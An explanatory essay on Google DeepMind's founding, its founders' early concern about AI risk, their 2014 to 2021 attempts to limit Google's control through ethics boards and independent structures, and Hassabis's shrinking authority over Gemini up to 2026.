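# Google DeepMind as a safety-founded lab inside Alphabet

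## What DeepMind is and how safety entered its founding

Google DeepMind is the unit of Google that develops the Gemini family of AI models. It descends from DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. The founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a 2023 TIME profile of Legg defined as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Few AI researchers took that aim seriously at the time. Gemini is now a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the best available. Its chatbot app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to staff messages published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

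Before the company existed, Legg had publicly warned that a machine of this kind might lead to catastrophe. Does the founders' concern still govern what the lab does, now that it is part of one of the world's largest companies? And if "safety-founded" is a fair description at all, does it fit only the lab, or also Alphabet, whose core business began as a search engine?

Here, a developer is safety-founded if concern about severe AI risk motivated its founders when they started it. It is safety-branded if it publicly presents safety as a main reason for its existence. A company can adopt or drop safety branding in any year, but nothing it does after its founding can change whether it was safety-founded.

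Concern about AI safety can motivate a lab's founders without becoming the lab's public identity. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, has both the motive and the identity. Worry about AI risk drove its founders, and it calls itself an AI safety and research company. OpenAI is a mixed case. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set it up as a non-profit in 2015, in part because Musk feared what Google might do with DeepMind. They promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, but most people now know OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT. DeepMind had at least one founder with a long record of concern about AI risk, but its pitch to investors and the public was about science.

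### Legg's early warnings

The evidence about Legg is strong, and much of it predates the company. Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he first put even odds on human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland.

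Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mostly mathematics. It builds on a theoretical model of an optimal agent by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence. In the last chapter, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea at all. He started from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965: designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Legg added that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, so anything far more intelligent would hold enormous power. He thought this might bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He did not claim the nightmare was likely, but argued that even a small chance of it in the foreseeable future justified preparing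 early. He reasoned that ethical thinking tends to trail technology, and that a society that waited until such machines looked imminent would not have enough time to think.

Legg wrote this when, by his own account, the subject was almost taboo among researchers. In the thesis he pointed readers to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit that treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction. He also won a $10,000 prize that bore the institute's name. An academic early in his career had little to gain from this association, so it is hard to read the warnings as marketing.

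Legg was blunter in a talk to about 50 people at a transhumanist group's meeting at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009) wrote up the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On his last slide, Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a petaflop (a million billion operations a second) and researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. He also assumed that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some of these designs would show enough promise to get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. He ended the slide with the problem that there would by then be "no practical theory of Friendly AI",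 meaning no worked-out way to make such a system safe for people.

Legg had met Hassabis that same year, when both were researchers at University College London. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, that the two bonded over a 2009 lecture, which may or may not have been the Halloween talk.

It is odd, given the talk, that within a year Legg had helped to start exactly the sort of group his slide described. DeepMind's first big result was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. As Hassabis explained at Stanford in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), the program used deep learning to interpret the picture and reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward, to choose its moves. Both methods are closely related to the second and third items on Legg's list.

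Legg had explained his reason for building AGI anyway in a 2009 blog post. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute believed that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that betting everything on a single, heavily constrained project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping the ones that stalled, while working on general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. Two years later, an interviewer asked him whether researchers should prove AI friendly before trying to build AGI. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet knew what an AGI would be or how it would work.

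This position is coherent, but it leaves much of the safety work until late. Within hours, a reader commented under Wood's post that if people can make AGI friendly only after they understand it, that is "possibly too late". A lab that plans to turn to safety when its designs become powerful also depends on whoever runs it then to allow the change. By the time Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that AGI now felt close at hand, DeepMind had belonged to Google for twelve years.

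Legg still spoke openly about AI risk after starting a company, at least at first. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, a blogging site whose users discuss AI risk at length, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a 2017 newspaper-style profile, reproduces part of his answer on extinction. He said humanity would probably die out eventually, but that it matters a great deal whether this happens within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought too few people were worried, but feared that once more were, large companies or governments might panic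 in secret and start an arms race.

Legg told TIME that he would also often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future. These accounts are good evidence that people who joined knew what some of their colleagues feared, but weaker evidence that DeepMind screened applicants for concern about safety. Legg's stated purpose was to see how applicants reacted to an idea that many people found "completely bonkers", and whether they could think comfortably beyond the current state of the art. An applicant who did not fear AGI could pass if they did not find the idea absurd.

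### The pitch, the money and the public face

From DeepMind's first year, what its founders feared, what they said the company was for, and how the public saw it were different things.

In 2010, Hassabis pitched the mission to venture capitalists as two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He recalled at Stanford, in the conversation that McDowell published, that people were "quite confused" by this. He meant building AGI, ideally learning something about the human mind on the way, and then using it to advance science and medicine. Neither step included safety. Hassabis did speak of AGI being "built in the right way", but he was referring to a learning system general enough to apply to almost anything. He was recalling the pitch sixteen years later and may have said more to investors than he remembered on stage. However, his recollection fits an account of a talk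 he gave that year. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, which reprints the opening of a magazine article, describes a nervous Hassabis, then 34, walking on stage in San Francisco in August 2010 to talk about different approaches to building AGI.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had wanted to work on AGI since he was a teenager, as the ultimate tool for science, and that he would have found some way to pursue it in academia if the company had not worked out. Fear of AI was therefore not his main motive. The evidence better supports a weak reading of "safety-founded", that the danger shaped how the founders wanted to pursue AGI, than a strong one, that it was why they started the lab. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI, and that he imagined gathering elite scientists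 at a secluded research centre to finish the work. At Stanford in 2026 he still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, and he called for regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

Less is known about what Suleyman feared in 2010. He was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. After the sale, he pressed harder than the other two for a board to oversee ethics and safety, but this later effort is only indirect evidence of why he joined. The claim that DeepMind was safety-founded rests mainly on Legg, with partial support from Hassabis.

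The early investors did not share one motive either. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article excerpted in JPT, the company initially raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel had told a conference in 2009 that he was more afraid of the Singularity, when machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours, taking too long to arrive than of a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

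Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser to it, had the opposite worry. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and that he was concerned it would then wipe them out, according to a listener's blog post the next day, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). GiveWell (2011) published a transcript of a discussion between Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that charity evaluator, about whether the Singularity Institute's work was worth funding. Karnofsky doubted that it was. He argued that in any given field, including the study of intelligence, a person working with a computer should surpass unaided people before a computer does so alone. Better tools would therefore probably arrive before AGI and make safety research done with the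 tools of 2011 moot.

Tallinn, who thought AI might kill everyone, invested in DeepMind and advised it. He was not its largest backer, and as an adviser he had no power to block its decisions.

Legg was the founder most closely identified with safety, but the public saw him least. According to a profile that NZEDGE summarised in 2017, he gave far fewer talks and interviews than Hassabis or Suleyman, though he led the company's safety work, which had recently included a "big red button" for switching off a misbehaving machine. DeepMind then had around 400 employees. The public knew the company for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win Hassabis a Nobel Prize.

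The emphasis has not changed much since. In the August 2026 messages, Hassabis wrote that getting the next steps right was critical to making AGI go well for humanity, and he called the lab "the AI engine room of Google". The word "safety" does not appear in his message or in Pichai's. By the definition above, DeepMind has never been a safety-branded company, or at least not to the degree that Anthropic is.

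### Dates and owners

The name "DeepMind" here means the company up to April 2023, and "Google DeepMind" the larger unit that followed it.

- September 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman start DeepMind in London.
- January 2014: Google buys it, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million, and agrees to set up an ethics board.
- 2015: Google reorganises itself under a new listed holding company, Alphabet.
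- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier.
- August 2026: Hassabis hands the running of the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu and becomes its chair, a change that Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported as following model delays and a string of senior departures.

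Shareholders own Alphabet, Alphabet owns Google, and Google owns Google DeepMind. The founders and their early backers sold their stakes in 2014. Thiel and others made a return of about 5,000%. Since the sale, no founder has been able to block a decision by voting shares in the lab. Any influence the founders kept had to come from the terms of the sale, their jobs, or Google's wish to keep them. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board.

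## How the founders tried to limit Google's control, 2014 to 2021

After the sale, the founders spent about seven years trying to hold Google to its promises and to persuade it to give up some control. The fullest account is in Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, which the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026. Most other evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Google has said little publicly about the talks.

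### The terms of the sale

Neither side has published the 2014 contract. Google reportedly agreed to run DeepMind as a separate unit, to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use (a promise that did not last), and to set up an ethics and safety board.

DeepMind was in a good position to ask for such terms because Hassabis did not need to sell. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (The Economist's magazine 1843, 2019) that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a way to fund research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating.

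Hodson also described a previously unreported document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the deal, senior London barristers drafted it and both parties signed it in the year before the purchase. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. A related arrangement barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

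The agreement is strong on paper. Google would own DeepMind, pay its bills and use its everyday research, but if DeepMind ever built AGI, the board would decide what happened to it. However, somebody would first have to rule that a particular system was AGI, and the public record does not show who that was. Until then, Google would be free to decide almost everything else. If the parties to the agreement were Google and DeepMind, Google controlled both from the day of the purchase and could presumably rewrite the deal unless the founders had rights under it as individuals. Even then, the founders would have had to sue their own employer to enforce those rights.

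Secrecy made enforcement even harder, because outsiders cannot complain that a company has ignored its ethics board if they do not know who the members are or what they advised. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Three years after the sale, Hurn (2017) reported in The Guardian that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

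### One meeting at SpaceX

In Mallaby's account, the safety board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. By December, Musk had helped start OpenAI. That alone would have made a second meeting difficult, because the board had to see AGI research to oversee it, and Google could hardly show its most sensitive work to the backer of a rival lab.

DeepMind was more positive about the board in public. At a press conference in January 2016, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about it. *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of Hurn's article, reports his answer that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". Hassabis added that it was an internal body and had done nothing major enough to announce. He said its purpose for now was largely to educate its own members, which means it was not yet restraining anyone.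 If Mallaby is right, the board had already held its only meeting, though Hassabis may have expected more.

Hodson's and Mallaby's accounts of the board are hard to reconcile. Hodson wrote in 2019 that the founders sat on a board with solid legal backing, "far from being a cosmetic concession". Mallaby writes that the board lapsed after a single meeting and that the founders spent the following years looking for a replacement. Both could be right about the legal agreement, since a contract can stay in force after the board it names stops meeting. But Mallaby's account explains the founders' behaviour much better, because people who already had secure legal control over AGI would have had little reason to spend years asking for a new company structure. Hodson's claim about the strength of the agreement also rests on one anonymous source. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the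 agreement, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

### A company beside Google

Google announced the creation of Alphabet in the same month as the SpaceX meeting, and this gave the founders another chance to limit Google's control. The new group was to include Google and separate companies for more speculative ventures. DeepMind could become one of those companies, which would keep it in the group but remove it from Google's management.

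The founders' plan included what Mallaby calls a 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent directors. Alphabet would have needed the votes of at least two independents to rush out a dangerous system over DeepMind's objections, and the founders would have needed as many to stop a release that Alphabet favoured. The plan would have taken real power from Alphabet, but given more of it to the independents than to the founders.

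The balanced board would also have been fragile if Alphabet remained the only shareholder. Under British company law, a simple majority of shareholder votes can remove a director, regardless of the director's contract. Alphabet could therefore have replaced directors who voted against it, unless DeepMind's constitution gave someone else special voting rights.

DeepMind was poorly placed to become independent because it relied on Google's money. Hodson reported that in 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Unlike a self-driving car company, which could hope to find customers outside Alphabet one day, DeepMind had no outside business that could have paid for its research.

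That is why outside money mattered to the founders. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion, and Mallaby describes a plan to raise $5 billion in all so that the founders could leave Google if it refused what they asked for. Google owned the company, but the founders could have taken employees with them. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and the mission than to the parent company, and he thought this loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over his only shareholder. Google would rather have let those researchers work for it more independently than lost them to Facebook or Apple.

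The plan was credible enough to be useful as a threat, but carrying it out would have been very risky. The founders would have left behind their code and Google's computers. They also had money at stake. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth about £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout. At the rate of spending the two sides discussed in 2018, $5 billion would have lasted only a little over three years. The founders never went through with the plan. Google kept talking to them until 2021, so they had no obvious moment to leave.

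In 2017 the founders told staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", meaning one that would serve the interests of the world and not only those of a shareholder. English law has no such category. The nearest ordinary model is probably the company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use. It has members instead of shareholders and normally pays no dividends. This structure would have solved the problem with the 3-3-3 board, since Alphabet would no longer have held shares that let it dismiss the directors. But it would have required Alphabet to give up a company it had bought for hundreds of millions of dollars and funded ever since, and it was unclear why Alphabet would agree.

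If the founders' main leverage was their researchers' loyalty, telling the staff before there was a final deal made it harder for Google to refuse. It also committed the founders to a promise they could not keep on their own.

The founders seemed to come close to limiting Google's control. A 2018 term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. That is more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million (about $660 million). A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal and is usually not binding, and this one never became a contract. Still, it suggests that the cost of supporting a more independent DeepMind was not enough to end the talks in 2018.

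But DeepMind would have relied on Alphabet for $1.5 billion a year, so it would still have had to worry about what Alphabet wanted, whatever DeepMind's own articles of association provided. The founders could have reduced this danger by making the payments unconditional, but the larger and less conditional the payments, the less Alphabet would have gotten in return.

### What became of outside overseers

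All these plans needed outsiders whom both sides could trust. During the talks, DeepMind and Google each tried a group of outside overseers and then shut it down. These two failures are much of the case against relying on outside overseers, though one is stronger evidence than the other.

The first group belonged to DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led from 2016. The division made Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. Streams needed patients' records, so Suleyman recruited unpaid reviewers from medicine, technology and public life. According to the panel's second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), its nine members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. In return, DeepMind asked only that they publish a report every year. In 2017, Hetan Shah, then head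 of the Royal Statistical Society, commended the arrangement in comments to the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy it.

The reviewers used this freedom to commission a security audit, which found some minor vulnerabilities, and a legal opinion on how DeepMind handled data. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to test the app. DeepMind conceded that it had been wrong to underestimate the rules and to think too little about its accountability to patients, and said it needed "to do better".

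But the panel could only review work and publish its findings, not halt a project or overrule a manager. Under rules agreed by 2018, the head of DeepMind's applied division made the final decision on each new reviewer. Suleyman held that post, and his work was what the panel reviewed. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside their annual report.

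One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had left by then. Several people told Hodson that he quit in December 2017 because he feared the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, considered the reviewers' role more radical than a director's because they could say what they liked, whereas directors owe their company confidentiality. Huppert has a point about disclosure, but directors can also vote, and the founders wanted votes from Alphabet. If Bracken's version is accurate, Suleyman was refusing to give outsiders a kind of power over his own division that he wanted Alphabet to give outsiders over DeepMind.

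In their 2018 report, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet later told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. They accepted that the law would still apply, but they worried about the promises that went further than the law. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make these promises hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. They also wanted it to explain how it meant to make money. DeepMind (2018) replied that it was still developing its business model and looked forward to sharing its ideas once they were further along.

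Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Julia Powles, a researcher in law and technology, called the move "trust demolition". DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled the data and that no contract would transfer without their consent. That is a fair answer on the legal position, but it does not help much with the reviewers' question about promises that no contract covered.

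DeepMind Health's review panel also closed because the unit's owner changed its plans. The reviewers had earlier asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's commitments in that event. In a news report carried by MacSurfer, a spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit what was now part of a global effort.

DeepMind had invited independent reviewers in and paid for their investigations, and they criticised it publicly. Their criticism was friendly, and they wanted the project to work. They wrote that people would suspect a hidden profit motive if DeepMind stayed vague, but that they did not themselves believe there was one. They were also encouraged by DeepMind's use of open standards, which would make it easier for hospitals to switch to a competitor. The same news report mentioned the panel's concern that DeepMind might use its access to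 data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet, a phrase harsher than the panel's report as a whole. A company that had volunteered for review might well feel that it had brought bad headlines on itself, and somebody who distrusts outside overseers could conclude that inviting them was a mistake, but a company should be able to accept criticism this friendly.

Google's own outside council on AI lasted only nine days. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was meant to complement Google's internal reviews of its AI work. It was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and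 Google employees began a letter demanding her removal over remarks that they considered transphobic. Google ended the council on 4 April, saying in an update to Walker's post that it had become clear the council could not work as Google wanted "in the current environment".

Google's own workers were at least as important as the social media critics Mallaby emphasizes. Their letter had about 2,500 signatures by the time Gizmodo reported the cancellation. For an executive weighing the founders' plans, the episode was a warning that choosing overseers could itself become a political fight. Filling the independent seats on a 3-3-3 board would have raised the same difficulty with far more at stake, since those directors might have decided what happened to AGI.

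The council never did any oversight, so it is weak evidence about how well oversight works. It would have met only a few times a year, with no power to decide anything. One of the experts MIT Technology Review asked about the collapse said such boards are "nobody's day job" and at worst provide cover. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted Vox's suggestions that a better council might meet more often, involve more of the people affected, and make specific recommendations in public, with Google explaining whether it had followed them and why. Schuett later noted in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that researchers had done little work on how such choices affect a board's ability to reduce risk. The collapse of one hastily assembled council in 2019 therefore doesn't show how a well-designed one would have done.

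### Google ends the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story in May. DeepMind's options had included a partial spinout and a non-profit structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). People familiar with the plans told the Journal that the founders had argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

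Two reasons for Google's refusal became public. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, reported the first, which was that Google told DeepMind non-profit status made no sense given how much it had already spent on the company. The second, which Mallaby attributes to Pichai, was that AI had become central to Google's core products.

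Pichai's reason is the better explanation, because the two sides could bargain over money. Google might have asked for a share of future profits or a permanent licence to use DeepMind's research, and by 2018 their talks had reached a figure of $15 billion. But if AI is central to search, advertising and everything else that Google sells, no payment makes up for letting another board decide what Google may use and when. By this reasoning, the more successful DeepMind's research became, the more reason Google had to keep control of it. The founders had assumed roughly the opposite, that more powerful AI would strengthen the case for removing it from one company's control.

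Alphabet's leadership had also changed. Hodson described Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and Alphabet's chief executive at the time, as a sympathiser at the highest level and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai took over at Alphabet while continuing to run Google. Pichai now had the last word on DeepMind's independence and was also responsible for the products that depended on its research. It is hard to know how much this change mattered, because Page had not completed a deal in the four years when he could have.

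DeepMind did get a body to review its work, but it was Google's own Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, already had a seat, and Lila Ibrahim was to join him, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). These two members with DeepMind backgrounds could raise objections, but both were employees of the group. Google's executives held the majority on the council, whereas the 3-3-3 plan would have given Alphabet's people a third of the votes.

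A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years to find the best way to support its research, and that it had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Operational autonomy meant that DeepMind could still run its own projects from day to day, but it had no right to refuse its owner, and two years later Google merged it with Google Brain.

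### Whether other companies could agree

Mallaby concludes from the story that competing companies will not agree on how to oversee powerful AI, since a single company in such favourable circumstances could not.

The founders negotiated under fairly favorable conditions. The talks involved only DeepMind and its parent company, with no foreign government or hostile rival taking part. The parent was rich, and its chief executive was sympathetic for most of the period. DeepMind earned almost nothing outside the group, so Alphabet would have given up little immediate income by loosening its control. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Google was under less pressure to turn research into products than it has been since. Bargaining would probably be harder now that the technology is worth more and the competitors are stronger.

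But the case was favourable more because of the people involved than because of their interests. The technology that the founders wanted to put beyond Google's control could transform the company's main business. Their request was also unusually demanding, because they wanted Google to surrender much of its authority over a lab it had bought. An outside auditor or a licensing authority, by contrast, can forbid a dangerous release and leave the company owning everything it has built. Google's refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether it would have accepted a narrower veto.

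Google would also have been acting alone. If it had accepted limits in 2018, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI would not have been bound by them. An agreement that binds all the leading developers is harder to negotiate but easier for each of them to keep, because complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Countries accept limits on their weapons under such agreements that they would never adopt alone. Someone still has to check compliance, and companies have obvious reasons to cheat. So Mallaby's inference is fairly strong where companies would have to restrain themselves voluntarily and much weaker where a government compels all of them at once. Pichai's objection that AI was too important to Google's products would explain why Google might lobby against such a law, but Google would still have to obey it.

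DeepMind's founders also made their task harder by selling first and then trying to regain a say in how Google would use what it had bought. Founders who write outside control into a company's constitution before taking large investments only have to persuade new shareholders to accept a limit, which is easier than persuading an existing owner to give something up. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried versions of this approach. DeepMind's case doesn't show how well it works, because its founders never got to try it.

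### Hassabis's verdict

Mallaby reports that Hassabis came to believe that governance structures do not produce safety, and that what counts is being "at the table" when important decisions come up.

He has some grounds for this. The 2014 safety board seems to have met once. The health panel had money, access and freedom of speech, but could not prevent its own closure. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but had to take him back within days after staff and investors revolted. In each case, people without a vote decided the matter because they controlled the budget or could threaten to leave.

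It is also a convenient view for someone who spent six years seeking a structure and did not get one. None of the arrangements that failed inside Google was the kind he had asked for. The safety board had no known way to enforce its decisions, the health panel could only advise, and the 3-3-3 board and the global interest company were never created. Their absence is evidence that Google would not give up control, but it does not show how the two bodies would have used that control.

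Relying on a leader's position in the company also has a weakness, because that leader's influence may not pass to a successor. The health reviewers raised this problem in 2018, when they asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if its managers left. When Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026, he stayed at Alphabet as chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that his successor, Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president and does not have the chief executive title that Hassabis held.

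## What Hassabis could decide inside Google, 2019 to 2026

After the talks failed, Hassabis in effect relied on his own influence instead of an independent board. He would be present when Google's executives decided what to build and release, and he would use their trust in him to protect safety. For this to work, he has to stay in his job and hold real authority over the models that could do harm. Google also has to consult him when a safer choice would cost it money, and at least sometimes take his advice.

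The idea has some merit, because outside directors meet a few times a year and mostly know what the company tells them. The head of a lab sees the research every day, chooses who works on it, and can slow down a worrying project without a vote. But Google could replace Hassabis at any time, and he might get tired of the job.

### A free hand in research

Hassabis had the most freedom when his decisions mattered least to Google's products. In a 2024 documentary, he said that the sale had let DeepMind run independently and "not deal with products, do pure research". Reuters quoted the remark in an investigation for which it interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors (bdnews24, 2025). But he had no authority over Google Brain, whose researchers had developed the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, so if Brain had trained a dangerous model, he could have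 objected but not stopped it.

Over dinner in Silicon Valley around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed to Hassabis that if either lab got close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two teams would then work together, according to Reuters. People familiar with the episode said OpenAI wanted to make sure neither lab cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined, preferring that DeepMind go ahead on its own.

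He may have had good reasons, since a promise between rivals to disclose when they are close to AGI is hard to check and easy to break. But some people who know him told Reuters that he prefers to act alone because he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. That belief fits with relying on having a say in decisions, since both make safety depend on him. It is less reassuring to anyone else, because the heads of other labs believe much the same about themselves, and people who each think they should reach AGI first will tend to race.

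Hassabis could also pass up revenue. DeepMind and the asset manager BlackRock began discussing AI for financial trading in 2015, and DeepMind later assigned more than 20 researchers and engineers to work on the problem independently. In simulations, its system sometimes beat the market. Former employees said Hassabis's focus was elsewhere, and the project fizzled out. Google evidently tolerated this while DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. But Hassabis neglected trading because he preferred science, so the case is weak evidence of what Google would have done if he had wanted to give up revenue for safety.

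### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. At about the same time, Hassabis told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*).

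A few months later, in April 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. Hassabis's message to staff, published as *Announcing Google DeepMind*, has a different emphasis from the interview. He wrote that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, and that this required "greater speed", better execution and simpler decision-making. He told staff the merger would help them reach a better future faster, and that they would work closely with Google's product teams.

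He also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research. Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and its members would come from across the merged groups. Five insiders, including Hassabis and Legg, were to decide the membership within days. Hassabis mentioned no outsiders in the announcement, though he had spent years asking Alphabet to give outsiders votes over DeepMind.

On paper, the merger brought Hassabis closer than he had ever been to the authority his theory depends on. Google's two main AI research groups now reported to him, and they were building Gemini, the model Google meant to put into nearly everything it sold. If he thought a model was too dangerous to train or release, Google Brain was no longer a separate group that could go ahead without him.

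But his refusals would also now do Google much more harm. In 2018, DeepMind could shelve a project with little effect on Google, whereas holding back Gemini would hurt the company in search, in cloud computing and in its contest with ChatGPT. The merger gave him a say over the important models, but it also gave Google stronger reasons to overrule him. The lab still had no outside customers. All of the more than $7.8 billion it took in over the five years to 2024 came from elsewhere in Google, according to British filings that the Reuters investigation cited.

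Staying with Google did have benefits. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google's cash gave DeepMind's scientists room for research with no obvious commercial use. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis had "counterpunched" against OpenAI. Gemini 3 was briefly the leading model in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Someone who trusts Hassabis might welcome this, since he has more influence over the industry when his lab is leading than when it has fallen behind.

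Yet Google's response also intensified a race that Hassabis, who ran one of the competing teams, thought dangerous. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. By the end of that month, Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, had sent employees a memo calling 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, according to a Fortune (2026) article on his return to the company.

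### Who ran Gemini

Hassabis held the title of chief executive for more than three years after the merger, but he seems to have run Gemini for only a small part of that time. Two people told Reuters that he handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after getting it started in 2023 (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Five said Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026.

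Google made part of this official in June 2025. Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the new title of chief AI architect, made him a senior vice president and had him report directly to Pichai (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Kavukcuoglu remained DeepMind's chief technology officer. As the executive shaping Gemini, he could now take questions to Pichai without going through Hassabis. Four of Cai's sources said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence in the following months.

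Brin also had influence, though he held no executive title. One source said he backed Kavukcuoglu, and another said he used his standing as Google's co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. At a town hall in April 2026, he told hundreds of employees to move faster. If Brin could redirect the lab's resources without holding a job there, Hassabis had less authority over its models than a chief executive would be expected to have.

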